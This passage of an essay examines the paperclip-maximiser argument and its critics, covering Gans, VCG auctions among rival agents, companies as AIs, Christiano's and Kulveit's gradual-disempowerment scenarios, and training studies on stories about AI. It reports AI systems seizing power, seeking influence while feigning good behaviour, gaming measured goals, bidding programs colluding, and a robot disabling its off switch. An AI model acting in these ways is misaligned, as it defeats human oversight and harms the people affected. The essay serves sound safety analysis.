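Gans's machine refrains from building a stronger AI because it is sure to lose control of it. If it had even a small chance of keeping control, a machine that values every paperclip equally might well build the stronger AI, for the same reason it would gamble on seizing the planet. The argument is therefore least reassuring about the paperclip maximiser, the machine it was meant to address.

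The assumptions are doubtful too. A machine could gain power by renting more computers and running copies of itself, which would share its goal. Research can also bring power, since a machine that could turn wood into metal, Gans's example of a harmless research task, would soon be very rich. On the other hand, his model rules out alliances, so the machine needs only to be stronger than the strongest single person. Real people have armies and police forces, which makes the machine's task harder than in the model.

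Gans raises some of these difficulties himself. He thinks that if the paperclip machine told its offspring to hand over whatever it seized, the offspring could never be sure it had finished and would keep gathering power, just as the broom keeps pouring water. But he can't say whether a machine could improve itself and keep its original goal, which would make the catastrophe possible again. The paperclip story also leaves out the person who deliberately builds an AI to gain power. In a shorter article for economists, Gans concludes that the greater risk is this "old-fashioned one", in which such an AI succeeds.

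### Could prices stop the paperclips?

Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, add rivals of about the same strength and a rule that makes each agent pay for the harm it does to the others. The rule is an auction known as a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. Each agent states how much each option is worth to it, the option with the highest total wins, and each agent pays an amount equal to the value the others lose because it takes part.

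Suppose a paperclip machine wants to build a factory on a field. The factory is worth 10 to the machine, and the field is worth 13 in total to the people who farm it and walk in it, so the field stays. If the factory were worth 20 to the machine, the machine would build it but would have to pay 13. Exaggerating doesn't help, because a machine that claimed 20 for a factory worth only 10 would win, pay 13 and end up 3 worse off.

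Ng and colleagues expect that, as the paperclips pile up, each further one will bring the machine less reward and everybody else will have more to gain from stopping it. Eventually the plan to stop production is worth more than the plan to continue, so the auction stops the machine.

The first change doesn't happen to a machine that values its billionth paperclip as much as its first, so it could keep outbidding everyone as long as it could pay. The second change matters only if the machine has to accept the result of the auction. Ng and colleagues assume a "more-or-less level playing field", and write that nobody could enforce the auction on powerful AI agents outside a platform built for it. If one machine is far ahead of the rest, production stops only if that machine's own goals lead it to stop.

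Rivals may also stop competing. In a simulation from the same paper, two oil refineries bid for 15,000 daily permits to emit greenhouse gases, sold in five equal lots. Learning programs did the bidding, and the price depended on what they were rewarded for:

| What each program was rewarded for | Average price of a permit |
|---|---|
| Its own profit | About $100 |
| The two refineries' joint profit | $0 |
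| Its own profit and the other's losses | About $550 |

The programs in the second row learned to keep the price at zero without communicating. Emissions still couldn't exceed the 15,000 tons that the permits allowed, compared with about 300,000 tons if pollution were free and unlimited. But the limit only works if an authority can shut down refineries that lack permits. Real AI agents can also cooperate to break rules, as hundreds did in the attack on Hugging Face.

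The story leaves out rivals, which is a serious omission. Rivals make it less likely that a machine with a small lead could take everything, and they give people possible allies. But they offer much less protection against a machine with a very large lead, like the one in the story.

### Is the paperclip maximiser really a company?

Elon Musk described an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) pointed out that technology start-ups already try to behave like this, by growing exponentially, destroying their competitors and ignoring the consequences. He argued that capitalists who imagine a superintelligence have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

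Chiang used to find it odd that these machines could solve any problem but never considered whether their plan was a good idea. Then he realised that companies lack this insight too. The people who run them may have it, but the market doesn't reward them for using it.

In *Dude, you broke the future!*, the novelist Charles Stross (2018) calls companies "very old, very slow AIs". Whatever its stated purpose, a company has to bring in money or it will go bankrupt or be bought by a rival. Stross treats revenue as a subgoal that almost every company shares, much as almost every machine in the stories has a reason to stay switched on. He says the car industry, together with the oil, road-building and insurance industries, amounts to a paperclip maximiser that kills about 1.25 million people a year as a side effect of selling cars.

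Stross also describes a partly successful defence that the paperclip story lacks, namely regulation. Regulators made carmakers fit seat belts and crumple zones. But companies can win over their regulators, and the law can be too slow. The European rule on website cookies arrived in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track people. Stross expects regulation to work even less well on AI that changes faster than companies do.

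Chiang thought these comparisons counted against the story. He accepted that the fears were probably sincere, but took them as evidence about technologists rather than about future AI. Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that a resemblance can't show that something doesn't exist. For example, calling the Pentagon's budget a black hole isn't evidence against real black holes. He also pointed out that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had developed the idea before Silicon Valley billionaires took it up. Wiener's bottle factory example came even earlier.

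Alexander is right that Chiang's comparison doesn't refute the argument about AI. But one of Alexander's readers rightly defended Chiang by pointing out that the essay is mainly about capitalism. Its warning about companies can hold even if a paperclip machine is possible.

The comparison with companies does more to extend the story. Slate Star Codex notes that Facebook "knows" people enjoy seeing their friends offline, because the people who work there know it, but has no incentive to act on this. Facebook is therefore a real case of knowing what people want without caring about it. A company might also build a machine with such a narrow goal because doing so could make money, which answers the objection that nobody would build one. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, a review of the paperclip game, criticises Bostrom for objecting to the race to build AI but not to the economic system that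 produces it.

The comparison with companies has limits. Bostrom had already concluded in 2003 that companies aren't superintelligent, because they aren't integrated enough to count as single minds and are much worse than individuals at many things. Companies are also made of people, who work limited hours, talk to journalists and sometimes refuse to do what they are told. A company would have trouble finding staff willing to carry out a plan as destructive as the paperclip maximiser's. This safeguard weakens as companies replace their employees with AI.

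### Catastrophes without a single machine

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described two ways AI could cause a catastrophe. He wrote that it would probably not happen the way people usually picture it, with one powerful machine surprising its makers and quickly defeating everybody.

In the first, AI makes society much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 600 of them. An AI system has to reduce the number of reports. Preventing 100 burglaries would remove about 60 reports. Making the form so tedious that a third of victims give up would remove 200 reports and prevent no burglaries. If similar systems ran companies, schools and news services, each measure would improve while people slowly lost the ability to tell what was happening or to change it. These systems would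 have the same fault as the tidying robot that neglects the vases, but a whole society would depend on them.

In the second scenario, training happens to produce some systems that seek influence, because seeking influence helps them score well. They behave well as long as it benefits them. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes many systems to fail at the same time, and people can't regain control.

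*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), argues that people could lose power even if no AI seeks it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, governments and companies will need people less and have less reason to listen to them. A government that lives on taxes from automated factories can ignore a strike. People might also lose influence over culture, and each loss would make the others harder to resist.

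| Account | AI systems involved | Speed | Must an AI seek power? | Why people can't correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | One | Usually sudden | Yes | It plans better than they do |
| Christiano's easily measured goals | Many | Gradual | No | The measures look good and people depend on the systems |
| Christiano's influence-seeking systems | Many | Gradual, then sudden | Yes | Too many systems fail at once |
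| Kulveit and colleagues | Many | Gradual | No | Institutions no longer need people |

Many objections to the paperclip story don't apply to these accounts. Neither Christiano's account nor Kulveit's relies on an AI with a single fixed goal, so the fact that today's models lack one doesn't count against them. An off switch also helps less, since there are thousands of systems and switching off any one of them would hurt whoever depends on it.

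But gradual accounts also have a difficulty, because people would have years to notice the problem. The theorem about omitted variables supports this objection, since an owner who can keep replacing a flawed objective can avoid the worst harm if the robot works slowly enough. AI systems that did what their users wanted could also warn them and help them organise. Anyone defending a gradual account has to explain why this wouldn't be enough.

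Christiano argues that the warning signs are also measures, and the systems learn to make them look good. Kulveit and colleagues rely more on competition, since a company that keeps its human staff may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that slows down may fall behind its neighbours. I find the second explanation stronger, because people can see a problem clearly and still fail to act together, as they have with climate change. But countries sometimes agree to limit something profitable, and neither explanation shows that they would fail to do so here.

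The paperclip story is therefore a poor guide to what to watch for. Someone who knows only that story will look for a machine that suddenly turns on its makers, and may not worry when a city's burglary figures keep improving.

### Are the stories about AI or about us?

Christiano and Kulveit replace one imagined future with others, but Erik Larson, a computer scientist who writes about the limits of AI, doubts that imagining futures teaches us much. In his Engelsberg Ideas essay *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026), he argues that thought experiments like the paperclip maximiser reveal less about AI than about "our own intuitions and fears".

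Larson compares the paperclip maximiser with famous earlier thought experiments. Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. A visitor walking around inside would find parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception. Einstein, at 16, wondered what the world would look like if he could run beside a beam of light.

Einstein's question gradually led to a theory that physicists could test, whereas philosophers still disagree about Leibniz's mill more than 300 years later. Parts of the paperclip argument are testable too. Researchers can check whether models resist shutdown and whether training produces goals that nobody intended, as it did for the agent that ran past its coin. But the argument still relies heavily on imagination when it assumes that the machine would have a goal with no limit and could defeat everybody who tried to stop it. Larson's complaint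 is strongest against these two assumptions.

Larson had attacked the second of them before. In his 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that computers can follow rules and find patterns in data but can't guess at the explanation for a surprising fact, as a detective does. He thought nobody knew how to program this, so there was no reason to expect a machine with general intelligence, let alone one that could make itself ever more intelligent. This objection is much weaker now that AI systems find proofs that had eluded mathematicians. However, proving theorems isn't the same as overpowering humanity, and nobody has evidence of a machine doing that.

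Defenders of the argument can make it without the story. Bensinger and colleagues, for example, list their claims without mentioning paperclips. Their first claim is that AI won't stop at human ability. They support it with Go, where within about a year AI went from never beating a professional to never losing to one. This is evidence for the claim, although Go is a game with fixed rules that both players accept. The later claims, about a superintelligent machine's goals and actions, are harder to support with examples.

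In the forum essay *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) criticises a different premise, the claim that machines with almost any goal will seek power and try to survive. Arepo, who writes as a non-expert, says that sweeping predictions like this one, made before any evidence was available, have very rarely proved correct. Arepo also finds the definition of instrumental convergence too vague to help predict much.

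The second complaint is partly fair, since people often slide from Bostrom's cautious version of the claim to Russell's much stronger one. But the coffee robot's reason to disable its switch follows from five stated assumptions, not from a prediction about the future of AI, and anyone can check the arithmetic. It is uncertain whether real systems meet those assumptions. The success rate depends on which predictions we include in the class. In 1960 Wiener made the sweeping prediction that learning machines would pursue their stated purpose in ways their owners didn't want, and he was right.

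A story can both reveal our fears and describe a real danger. People feared plagues long before anyone knew about bacteria. The plagues were real, even though the fear was not evidence about how they spread.

### What happens when the machines read the stories?

Language models now learn from enormous amounts of text, including the paperclip maximiser, HAL 9000 and years of argument about machines that deceive their makers. If a model learns from this text how an AI is supposed to behave, the stories might help cause the dangers they describe. Larson's criticism and most of the others miss this possibility because they assume that a story about AI has no effect on AI itself, as was the case in 2003.

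Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training language models from scratch on different text. They trained one model on ordinary web pages. For another, they removed most of the text about AI, discarding about 9% of the main training data. They trained two more on the ordinary pages plus millions of invented documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The invented documents made up about 1% of the total and included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

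The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations and asked it to choose between two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The invented documents covered the situations that the researchers had drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action:

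| What the model read | Situations from articles | Situations from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages | 45% | 40% |
| Web pages with most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web pages plus documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web pages plus documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The second row supports the worry, since the model trained on little text about AI chose the harmful action less often. The third row supports it much less. Thousands of extra documents about each situation raised the rate by only 6 percentage points, and made no difference in situations the documents didn't cover. Choosing at random would also score 50%, so a score of 51% needn't mean that the model had learned to prefer harm.

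The good examples had a far larger effect, which carried over to new situations and lasted through the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. After that further training, and when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary web pages still chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about AIs behaving well. The model trained on text about AIs behaving badly now did better than the one trained only on ordinary pages. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training.

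The good documents still work when they are added late. Adding them only in the last 1% of the initial training gave a final rate of 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. However, average scores on tests of general ability fell by 2–4 percentage points.

These were small models, far behind the leading ones, and each kind was trained only once. Choosing between two written answers is also much easier than behaving well throughout a long task. And since the text about AI ranged from novels to technical papers, the experiment can't isolate the effect of the paperclip story. The results do suggest that deleting the story would be a poor remedy. In many of the good documents, the AI considers the harmful action and decides against it, so training on them still exposes a model to what could go wrong.

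Anthropic has found something similar with its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older versions of Claude in several ways and measured how often they misbehaved in fictional dilemmas. Stories about AIs behaving well helped, as did documents explaining how Claude should act and why. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on one test to about zero. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Effective training seems to require both examples of good behaviour and the reasons for it.

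Stories can also supply rules for a model to follow. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) asked a language model to recall the important decisions that robots and AIs make in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and to write rules that would prevent the bad ones. They then put questions based on these decisions to Google's Gemini. One question put Gemini in the role of the paperclip machine, able to turn every atom on Earth, including those in people, into paperclips. With the rules in its instructions, Gemini rejected this plan and approved of stopping to ask its creators what they wanted.

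Across all the questions that people had also answered, Gemini agreed with people 79.4% of the time without the rules and 95.8% with the rules. The fictional machines' decisions agreed with people only 21.2% of the time. Gemini's scores are based on its answers about what it would do. A model's actions can differ from such answers, as the coding models that recognised their own cheating show.

The rules also kept some of the fiction's assumptions. One rule, based on *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot", barred the machine from starting violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense". A coffee robot that followed this rule might conclude that it was allowed to fight anyone who reached for its off switch. Sermanet and colleagues noticed the problem and used a language model to look for faults in the rules and amend them.
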